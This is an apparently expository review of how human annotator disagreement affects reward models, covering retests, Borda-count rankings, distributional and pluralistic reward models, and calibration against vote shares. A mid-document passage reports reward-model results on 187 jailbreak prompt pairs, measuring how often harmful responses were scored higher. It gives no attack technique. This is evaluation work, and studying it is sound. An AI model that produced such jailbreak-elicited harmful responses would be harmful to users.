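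Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would vote on other items. Both models predicted the votes less well after the researchers removed the labels that VariErr's four annotators had identified as errors. The annotators may have withdrawn labels that many other people would choose, or removing labels from such a small dataset may have left too little information about how votes divide. Removing withdrawn labels therefore does not guarantee that a dataset will represent a population's views better.

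### Reasons for preferences

No published study appears to have used both of VariErr's rounds on preference pairs. The closest is *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that send messages or take other actions for a user. Annotators compared two possible agent responses, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. They could then revise their answers after seeing an AI-generated summary of the information in each response. The summary made no judgement about privacy.

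The order helps to separate oversights from differences in judgement. If an annotator changes their choice after learning that one message included a medical detail, they probably missed it the first time. If two people see the same summary and still disagree, inattention is a less likely explanation. But the summary could also influence people's choices by drawing attention to details they would otherwise have considered unimportant.

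Two annotators chose the same response 78.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. A language model checked whether the annotators' explanations were specific enough, and the team reviewed annotators who wrote many poor ones. Nobody asked the annotators to judge one another's explanations, or their own later. The 22 per cent of cases where they disagreed may therefore include both mistakes and real differences over privacy.

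Developers can also look for contradictions within the labels they already have. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a pair as an error if the preferred response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, for example "normal" against "good". It treats other conflicts as subjective disagreement. This method needs no new labels, but a contradiction isn't always an error. As Slovic described, people can sincerely favour one option when choosing and another when rating.

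### Predicting who will dissent

If an annotator disagrees with the majority because of a stable preference, their other choices should help to predict the disagreement. Suppose an annotator departs from the majority on 30 of 100 pairs and picks the shorter response in 27 of those 30. If the majority chose the longer response in 60 of the 100 pairs, random errors would lead the annotator to pick the shorter one about 18 times, rather than the 15 expected from an even split. 27 is still far more than that, so this annotator probably favours brevity. Profiles of individual readers' tastes in creative writing rest on the same idea.

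Gordon and colleagues predicted each annotator's answers from those of people who had judged other items similarly, as a recommender system does with films. Even a perfect predictor of annotators' stable preferences would get a fraction e of the labels wrong, because it could not predict their accidental errors. When a dataset has no repeated judgements, the predictor's error rate can therefore serve as an estimate of e.

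The predictor can be a poor substitute for retests. In the adult-content data, it got 22.6 per cent of labels wrong, although retests put e at 5.4 per cent. People would probably have repeated most of the answers it failed to predict. Gordon and colleagues note that the method is poorly suited to a stable opinion that no group of other annotators shares. A developer who treated every unpredictable vote as noise would first remove the preferences that the fewest other people share.

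*NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model and information about annotators' backgrounds to identify groups that consistently disagree with the majority, so that their labels aren't discarded along with scattered mistakes. This protects a minority view only if the people who hold it share a background that the developer has recorded.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in VariErr by measuring how much acceptance of an explanation depended on the item, the judge, and the particular pairing of the explanation's author and judge. Differences between judges accounted for slightly more variation (a variance of 1.16) than differences between items (0.94). The pairings added 0.23, which the researchers interpret as a sign that some people consistently understand one another better than others do. They conclude that the data fit individual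 interpretations better than a single shared truth.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. There were only four judges, so one unusually strict person could produce much of the variation between them. In four of the 16 combinations of author and judge, people judged their own explanations and may have been kinder to them. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that two annotators may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, and that a stable split may separate experts from novices.

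Successfully predicting dissent doesn't rule out error either, as Peters and colleagues showed with mistaken search ratings. The factors that predict dissent can help identify its cause. If annotators dissent more when they work quickly or are new to the task, carelessness or inexperience is a likely cause. If they dissent whenever the majority prefers a long response, they may prefer brevity or be using length as a shortcut.

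### When a misreading is consistent

In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One says true both times. The other, who lacks medical knowledge, says false both times, and so is consistent but wrong. In another of their examples, one person twice calls the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another twice calls it inoffensive. The answers follow the same pattern in both examples, but only the disagreement about vitamin D could be settled by a fact.

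Preference labels have the same problem when annotators read "helpful" differently. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "containing the most information". A user writes that their father has died and asks how to tell their children. The annotator prefers a long list of advice to a shorter, warmer reply, and would make the same choice next month. The annotator explains that the list covers more situations, and still accepts that explanation later. The annotator's other choices also predict this one. Every test points to a settled preference, even if the developer meant something else by "helpful".

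The developer could learn more by changing the instructions to define helpfulness as meeting the user's practical and emotional needs, then showing the annotator a similar pair. If the annotator now chooses the warmer reply, the earlier disagreement depended on the meaning of "helpfulness". If not, the annotator may really believe that information is what a grieving parent needs. Liu and colleagues found that language models labelled pairs better when they were told which preference to apply, although trained human annotators still met pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context.

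Even if all annotators agree under the new definition, the definition may still poorly describe what users want. In this example, checking that would require asking people who have had to break such news which of the two replies they would rather have received.

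## What one reward score does with a divided population

Suppose a developer knows that annotators want different things but still trains an ordinary reward model on their pooled votes. The model gives each response one score, so training has to combine the conflicting preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how it does this.

They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a company asks users of a college admissions assistant whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for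 students who need the grant to afford college.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

1. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would reduce the total penalty.
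2. When the score of response A rises slightly, the penalty for each pair containing A changes in proportion to the predicted probability that A wins minus the share of annotators who chose A. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero across all of A's pairs.
3. A's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, and the same is true of every other response.
4. All responses face the same set of alternatives, so a higher predicted win rate requires a higher score. The response with the highest actual win rate must come first.

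The scores have to reproduce each response's average, but they can be wrong about individual pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this property to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, published more than 20 years before the Bradley-Terry paper.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

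| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival 60:40, but B has a higher average than A because everyone prefers B to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B about 0.31 above A, and C about 1.24 below A. These scores predict that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A and 82 per cent prefer B to C. The actual figures are 40 and 100 per cent. The two errors cancel out, so B's predicted average is 0.7, as the proof requires.

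When a developer tests this reward model on A against B, pairwise accuracy counts an error because the majority label is A but the model scores B higher. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix the error.

If C is removed, A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding a near-copy of C instead raises B's win rate to 0.8. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a corrected training method that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must still decide which responses count as close.

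Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If slightly more than 20 of every 100 annotators, all from the group that prefers A, falsely said they preferred C to B, B's win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive, although annotators could exploit it only if they had some idea of how others were voting.

### When the result applies

The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also assumes training uses the vote shares. If the developer first replaces each vote with the majority label for that pair, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that counts majority victories.

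Many datasets have only one annotator per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that training on such data respects the majority in each pair. But the majority here is just one annotator's vote, and in the example a single annotator would choose B over A 40 per cent of the time.

The reversal also requires at least three responses, and many datasets have only two per prompt. With two responses and unrestricted scores, the one with more votes always gets the higher score. A reward model could still learn a similar reversal across prompts. If cautious answers nearly always beat careless ones, while blunt answers divide people, the model might score cautious answers above blunt ones even on prompts where most people prefer the blunt answer. This is plausible, but Siththaranjan and colleagues compared learned scores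 directly with Borda counts only in a toy problem.

In that problem, each option had a position between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their position to everyone. Options at 0.8 or above were worth twice their position half the time and nothing the other half. An option at 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it won only half its comparisons, the same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

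Real reward models also use the same parameters to score every response, which can distort their rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

Borda count causes less trouble if disagreement is labelling error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, ranking responses by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average value if random errors of judgement are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

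### What a 50:50 vote leaves out

Suppose people have no preference between the responses in one pair and choose at random, while another pair splits them into two firm camps of equal size. Both votes come out at 50:50, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses in each pair equal scores. The developer can use either response from the first pair, but either response from the second will disappoint half the users.

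The votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. If response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, it is better than A on average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it is worse on average. The vote is 50:50 in both cases, so no training method that uses only these votes can rank the responses correctly in both.

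As with retests, asking each person more than once helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends collecting rankings of three or more responses. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is.

Some sets of preferences do not fit any single score. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these votes, A would have to score 0.69 higher than B, B 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A, which is impossible. Training gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts 50:50 for every pair.

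A more detailed reward model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Dong and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes more responses loses less information but also has to fit more of these cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One proposed remedy keeps the single score but changes the gap between the scores of two responses. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained a reward model to separate the scores further when those judgements agreed. They tested it on 150 pairs for which three annotators had estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response. On the 106 pairs with several valid answers, the correlation between the predictions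 and the annotators' estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, though with so few pairs this could be chance. A small gap would still not show whether people were indifferent or divided.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and calculates:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

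Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the probability is 76 per cent when both standard deviations are 1, and 59 per cent when both are 3. The other version predicts how likely a response is to receive each of ten evenly spaced scores.

This design can represent a tie as two narrow ranges with the same mean, and a disagreement between groups as two wide ones. Both predict a 50:50 split, so votes on that pair of responses alone can't distinguish them. The model has to learn the difference from comparisons with other responses. For example, a response that everyone finds acceptable will almost always beat a poor one, while a response that half the people hate may beat it only half the time.

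The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The team withheld the criterion from the reward model, but the prompts revealed it, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the annotators, it agreed with them only 63 per cent of the time.

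The conflict showed up in the reward models' scores. The mean-and-spread version attributed 89 per cent of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent when trained on harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent when trained on both. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and much of it came from machine labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences in people's tastes.

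The team also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
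| Ten possible scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low end" is the score at the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted range. Both versions did worse than the single score when the team used their means, so the improvement came from judging each response by its near-worst score. This makes sense for dangerous requests, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response. In a dispute about style, the same rule would penalise any response that some people strongly disliked, even if most people loved it. The rule also depends on estimating the spread well, and Zhang and colleagues found that later models of this kind were only modestly better than chance at detecting contested pairs.

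### Several reward functions instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single score with a set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that response. In the example with A, B and C, one reward function with weight 0.6 would rank them A, B, C, and another with weight 0.4 would rank them B, C, A. The two reproduce all three votes exactly. A developer can then train a separate language model on each reward function.

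The paper proves that some set of k reward functions can estimate the true vote shares with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k), so a set of only 25 can typically get within about 10 percentage points. It also proves that the loss in accuracy is limited if a developer removes reward functions that represent extreme views.

Finding a perfect set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add one at a time. The first is trained on the vote shares. Each later one is trained on the difference between the actual shares and the current set's predictions. After each addition, the researchers recalculate all the weights. If annotators split 60:40 in favour of A and the first reward function chooses A, it overstates support for A by 40 points, which pushes the next one towards B. The method doesn't require a record of which annotator cast which vote.

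The researchers built sets of eight from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of votes | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 84% |

The error here is the mean squared error of the predicted vote shares, also called the Brier score. On every dataset, two to four reward functions together had a lower error than the best possible single one, and the gains levelled off at about six.

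This comparison is weak because the researchers treat the single reward function's output as an all-or-nothing prediction. If annotators split 60:40 for A and the function favours A, it is counted as predicting 100 per cent, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Guessing 50:50 gives an error of only 0.01. Guessing 50:50 on every pair beats the best all-or-nothing predictions whenever the average majority share is below 75 per cent, as it is in MultiPref and, narrowly, in HelpSteer2. The Reddit result is better evidence, because guessing 50:50 would fail there. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a share such as 60 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show that several reward functions predict vote shares better than one.

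The researchers also had each reward function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. They interpret this as a sign of distinct preferences, but inaccurate reward functions would also produce different rankings. In one hand-picked example, a user asks whether the Bible is based on facts. The responses ranked highest by the first five reward functions are all cautious and neutral, and differ mainly in length and emphasis.

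The paper acknowledges that many different sets can fit the same votes, and it aims only to find one of them. Since the votes don't show why annotators chose as they did, a calibrated set will reproduce indifference and mistakes as if they were opposing preferences.

### Choosing a response

A developer with a perfect record of everyone's preferences would still have to decide what a single model should say. The table shows what users would get in the example if their preferences matched the annotators'. In the third row, the developer follows one of the paper's suggestions by picking a reward function at random according to its weight and using the language model trained on it.

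| Policy | Users who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Always B | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Always giving B looks like a reasonable compromise, because nobody gets their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the strength of Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over those that only a narrow majority prefers. On this argument, the reward model that scored B above A was right, and the majority label was a poor test of it.

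However, whether B is better depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority rate A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the minority rate B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B then averages 9.4 and A only 6. If the majority instead rate B at 1, and the minority rate B at 2 and C at 1, A still averages 6 but B averages only 1.4, even though everyone's rankings, and therefore their votes, are the same. Halpern and colleagues also report a long-standing criticism that Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

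Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that uses no reward scores. It trains a model whose responses would be preferred to those of any other model at least half the time, on average. In the example it always gives A, and in the three-way cycle it gives each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that when annotators reliably notice small differences in value, the worst-case loss of average value is at least about twice as large under standard training as under Nash learning. This guarantee covers only the worst case, and Nash learning would still choose A in the example where B averages 9.4.

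A model trained on a single score can still give different responses. If it starts out giving A, B and C equally often, mild training on the fitted scores would make it give B about 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With ten times the training pressure, B's share would be about 95 per cent. Developers can preserve some variety by training less aggressively, but users would get one response or the other at random.

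Another of the paper's suggestions is for the system to ask users what they want and use the reward function that fits best, so that every user could get their first choice. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

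## Scoring reward models against the spread of human votes

A developer can test a reward model against vote shares instead of majority labels. An ordinary reward model needs no changes for this test, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. How accurate its predictions appear depends on the votes and on how the developer measures error.

### What each measure rewards

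In the formulas below, p is the share of annotators who chose response A, and q is the probability the model gives to A.

Accuracy measures only whether the model and the majority label favour the same response. Regret also uses only the model's choice of response, but it depends on how the votes were split. It is the share of annotators who would be disappointed by the model's choice minus the share who would be disappointed by the majority's choice. If 90 per cent of annotators chose A, picking B gives a regret of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If 60 per cent chose A, picking B gives a regret of 0.2, and on an even split the regret is zero.

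Cross-entropy is the training penalty for a soft label, used as a test:

cross-entropy = −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities, q, equal the shares of annotator votes, p. The penalty has no upper limit, so a model that is nearly certain of A receives a large penalty for each annotator who chose B. Researchers often subtract the lowest value that the votes allow, so that a perfect prediction scores zero. This gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

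The Brier score, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* and other recent work use it, is the squared difference between the prediction and the vote share:

Brier score = (q − p)²

It can't exceed 1, so a single overconfident prediction has less influence on the average than it does under cross-entropy.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions, such as the predicted and actual shares of annotators who give each rating from 1 to 5. It takes the midpoint M between the predicted distribution Q and the actual one P, then averages their KL divergences from it:

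Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. It stays finite even if the model gave no probability to a rating that somebody chose, but it ignores the order of the ratings. If every annotator gives a 5, a model that predicts all 4s scores as badly as one that predicts all 1s. The ranked probability score, which compares running totals along the scale, gives the first model a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 4.

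### Why the true share is the best answer

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. Suppose a share p of the population prefers A, the model reports q, and the developer checks the report against one randomly chosen person. The squared error is (1 − q)² if that person prefers A and q² if not, so the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

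The model can't change the last term, which depends only on how divided people are. The first term is zero only when the reported share q equals the true share p. If the true share is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.40.

Some reasonable-looking penalties don't work this way. If the developer used the plain difference instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so a model trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate.

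*Judging with Confidence* proves that a language model judge trained on only one vote per pair earns the highest reward by reporting the share of the population that prefers each response. This holds whether the reward is based on the Brier score or on a version of cross-entropy that limits extreme penalties. In practice, the judge has to learn these shares from many similar pairs, because a single vote is little evidence of how people divide on one pair.

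When each pair has few votes, reporting the true share does not give the lowest average Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the true share is 0.6 and each pair has one vote, the lowest average comes from reporting about 0.66. This bias shrinks as votes accumulate, but it is a reason to train on cross-entropy or the Brier score even if the published results use Jensen-Shannon.

### Two models that trade places

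Suppose 90 per cent of annotators choose A in one pair and 60 per cent choose A in another. Model X predicts 95 per cent for both. Model Y predicts 85 per cent for the first and 45 per cent for the second.

| Measure, averaged over the two pairs | Model X | Model Y | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Regret | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
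| Brier score | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0 |

X scores better on the two measures that use only the models' choices, and Y scores better on the three that use their probabilities. Y loses half its accuracy because its prediction of 45 per cent is on the wrong side of 50 per cent, even though it is closer to 60 per cent than X's prediction is.

X is the better model for a developer who has to pick one response for everybody, because its picks would please 75 per cent of annotators on average, compared with 65 per cent for Y's. Y is better for finding the pairs that people disagree on. For example, a developer who asks users a clarifying question whenever the prediction falls between 30 and 70 per cent would ask about the second pair with Y and about neither pair with X.

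The choice is harder when the scores will train another model. In standard RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the score gap determines how far training shifts the odds between two responses. At a moderate penalty, X's scores would multiply the odds of A by 19 in both pairs. Scores that matched the votes would multiply them by 9 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. Training on X's scores would therefore favour a response that 40 per cent of people reject as strongly as one that 10 per cent reject. Y's scores would multiply the odds by 5.7 in the first pair and by 0.8 in the second, which slightly favours the less popular response.

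A developer can partly correct X with temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by the same number. Dividing by about 2.7 turns both predictions into 75 per cent. That lowers X's Brier score to 0.0225 and leaves its accuracy at 100 per cent, but Y still scores better because X gives both pairs the same prediction.

### The ceiling on accuracy

No model can match individual votes more than 70 per cent of the time on a pair that splits people 70:30, unless it knows something about each voter. If the model picks A with probability r, it agrees with a randomly chosen person

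0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

of the time. This is highest, at 70 per cent, when the model always picks A. A model that imitates the population by picking A 70 per cent of the time agrees with only 58 per cent of votes.

For a whole dataset, the ceiling is the average share of annotators who chose the majority response. It is 63 per cent for MultiPref and 84 per cent for the summaries in Reddit TL;DR, according to the figures in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A model that matched 62 per cent of individual votes would be almost at the ceiling on MultiPref but 22 percentage points below it on Reddit TL;DR.

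Accuracy against majority labels has a different ceiling. When 70 per cent of annotators in the population prefer response A, a panel of five produces a majority for A only 84 per cent of the time, so a model that always picked the more popular response would score about 84 per cent on such pairs. It would score 100 per cent if every label recorded the true majority.

### Calibration against the majority label

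A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Among all the pairs where it gives response A a 70 per cent chance of winning, A should win 70 per cent of the time. Researchers usually group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

A reward model's measured calibration depends on whether it is scored against individual votes or majority labels. If a thousand pairs each split people 60:40, a model that gives the more popular response a 60 per cent probability on every pair is perfectly calibrated to the individual votes. Against majority labels, it is right every time with only 60 per cent confidence, so it appears underconfident by 40 points. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue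 that this makes calibration to the majority unsound wherever people inherently disagree. They propose comparing a model's predictions with the votes on each item, including how often people chose each label and how evenly they split.

The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained text classifiers on 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and tested them on 467 others. In this dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. A classifier trained on majority labels had a calibration error of 3.6 per cent against the majority labels and 9.0 per cent against the vote shares. A classifier trained on vote shares had errors of 9.8 and 3.1 per cent. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.9 and 77.8 per cent.

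In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using majority labels to correct a model's confidence. They began with an artificial problem in which annotators agreed on two groups of points and split 70:30 on a third. Temperature scaling against majority labels cut the calibration error measured on those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the error measured against the annotators' actual distribution from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. The scaling made the classifier more confident about the points that divided annotators, because the majority label for those points never varied.

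Majority labels did less harm on real votes. The table shows calibration error against individual votes for an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10H, where about 51 people labelled each picture, and a text classifier tested on ChaosNLI.

| Labels used for temperature scaling | Images | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Full vote shares | 1.5% | 3.2% |
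| One random vote per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Adjusting to majority labels helped in both cases, but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement on the images. On the sentences, it left about three times as much error as adjusting to vote shares. Using one random vote per item worked as well as using all the votes, which is encouraging for developers who can afford only one annotator per pair. However, temperature scaling sets a single number for the whole dataset, so it needs far less information than predicting the split on each pair.

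Neither Kohli nor Tao and colleagues tested reward models, but Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) did in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, using RewardBench 2. They converted each model's scores for four responses into the probability that each response was best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. But each set of four responses they used has only one correct response, so the test can't show whether a reward model becomes less confident when people disagree.

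A reward model can be well calibrated against individual votes and still make large errors on particular pairs. In the earlier example, rescaled X predicts 75 per cent for pairs with vote shares of 90 and 60 per cent. The average share is also 75 per cent, so X has no calibration error, although it is off by 15 points on each pair. Y's predictions are off by 5 and 15 points, so Y scores worse on calibration even though it is closer to the votes overall. A developer who cares about individual pairs also needs the Brier score or cross-entropy.

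### Training judges to predict vote shares

Most recent attempts to predict vote shares use language model judges instead of reward models. *Judging with Confidence* (October 2025) trained two small judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to read two responses and state the probability that the second was better. One version learned to imitate the observed vote share on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. Another used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The paper then compared the predictions with ten votes on each of 1,000 new prompts.

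| Method | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, asked to reason first | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitating ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement on single votes, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement on single votes, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the best results on both judges and made their verdicts depend less on which response came first. After this training, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when it was only prompted to reason. Still, temperature scaling beat imitation on Gemma and came close to the best result. Gemma's error of 0.076 means it typically missed the vote share by about 28 points. Sampling error from using ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

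The researchers attribute the advantage of single votes over ten-vote shares to the wider range of prompts. That is plausible, but they also changed the training method, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The larger weakness is that Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, supplied these votes instead of people. The experiment shows that one model can learn to predict another's variation, which may differ from human disagreement. A second test used human judgements on 1,000 pairs, with three experts judging each. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with 73.2 per cent of the majority labels, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4. That test measured accuracy and did not measure whether the judge predicted how the experts would divide.

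Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges on human votes. To allow for sampling error, their method trains the judge on whichever distribution close to the observed votes it currently predicts worst. They report that these judges matched human distributions more closely than judges trained on the most common label. One of their four datasets, MT-Bench, contains human preferences between AI responses, but some of its comparisons may have had only one reviewer, which would make them look unanimous.

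In *Human-Residual Steering* (October 2026), Lyu, Do and Pergola tried to correct judges without retraining them. As a judge processes an item, its layers pass along a list of numbers that represents what it has processed so far. They trained a small add-on that adjusts this list at one layer to bring the judge's final probabilities closer to the human ratings. The add-on learned from individual ratings and had about 115,000 adjustable values, compared with 10.1 million for a version of Chen and colleagues' method.

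The Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, has a maximum of about 0.83. Across 14 benchmarks, the average distance for a Qwen judge fell from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only adjusted the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377, and the retraining method reached 0.338.

Results improved less on the two benchmarks closest to reward modelling. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the distance fell from 0.542 to 0.432. On coding comparisons from HelpSteer3, it fell from 0.641 to 0.546, the worst final result of the 14 benchmarks. This fits the earlier finding by Ni and colleagues that language models predict disagreement on HelpSteer2 poorly.

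Some of the remaining distance comes from having few annotators. If 60 per cent of people prefer A but all three annotators happen to choose it, a perfect prediction of 60 per cent still gets a distance of 0.40. Lyu and colleagues also calculated the best adjustment for each item from its own human ratings, which reduced the average distance to 0.179. The judge can therefore produce a distribution close to the right one, but the add-on often fails to predict the adjustment a new item needs.

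The corrected judges were still useful for estimating population-wide statistics. Lyu and colleagues did this on the two HelpSteer benchmarks by combining the judge's predictions with human ratings for a tenth of the items. Without the judge, they would have needed 38 to 39 per cent more human-rated items to get equally precise estimates. The method needs human ratings for each new criterion, transfers poorly between benchmarks, and sometimes makes good predictions worse.

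### How many annotators are enough?

The standard error of a vote share is largest when people are evenly split, at 0.29 with three annotators and 0.05 with a hundred. Three annotators will all agree on a quarter of evenly split pairs, so a unanimous panel of three is weak evidence of consensus.

Kohli tested how much this matters for training. Classifiers learned from random samples of the 100 ChaosNLI judgements, and Kohli compared them with classifiers trained on majority labels. Kohli measured the improvement in how closely predictions matched the votes, using KL divergence, and in how well a classifier's uncertainty tracked human disagreement from item to item. The table gives each improvement as a percentage of the improvement from using all 100 judgements.

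| Annotators per item | Largest typical sampling error | Matching the votes | Tracking which items divide people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

About ten annotators were enough for most of the first improvement, while the second needed 20 to 50. A smaller test on 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety showed the same pattern, with three annotators giving 90 per cent of the first improvement and 62 per cent of the second. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ on other tasks.

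A cheaper approach is to make every training label slightly uncertain, for example by lowering it from 100 to 90 per cent. Kohli found that this brought predictions closer to the votes on average but did not help the classifier identify divisive items. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, while training on real vote shares raised it to 0.64.

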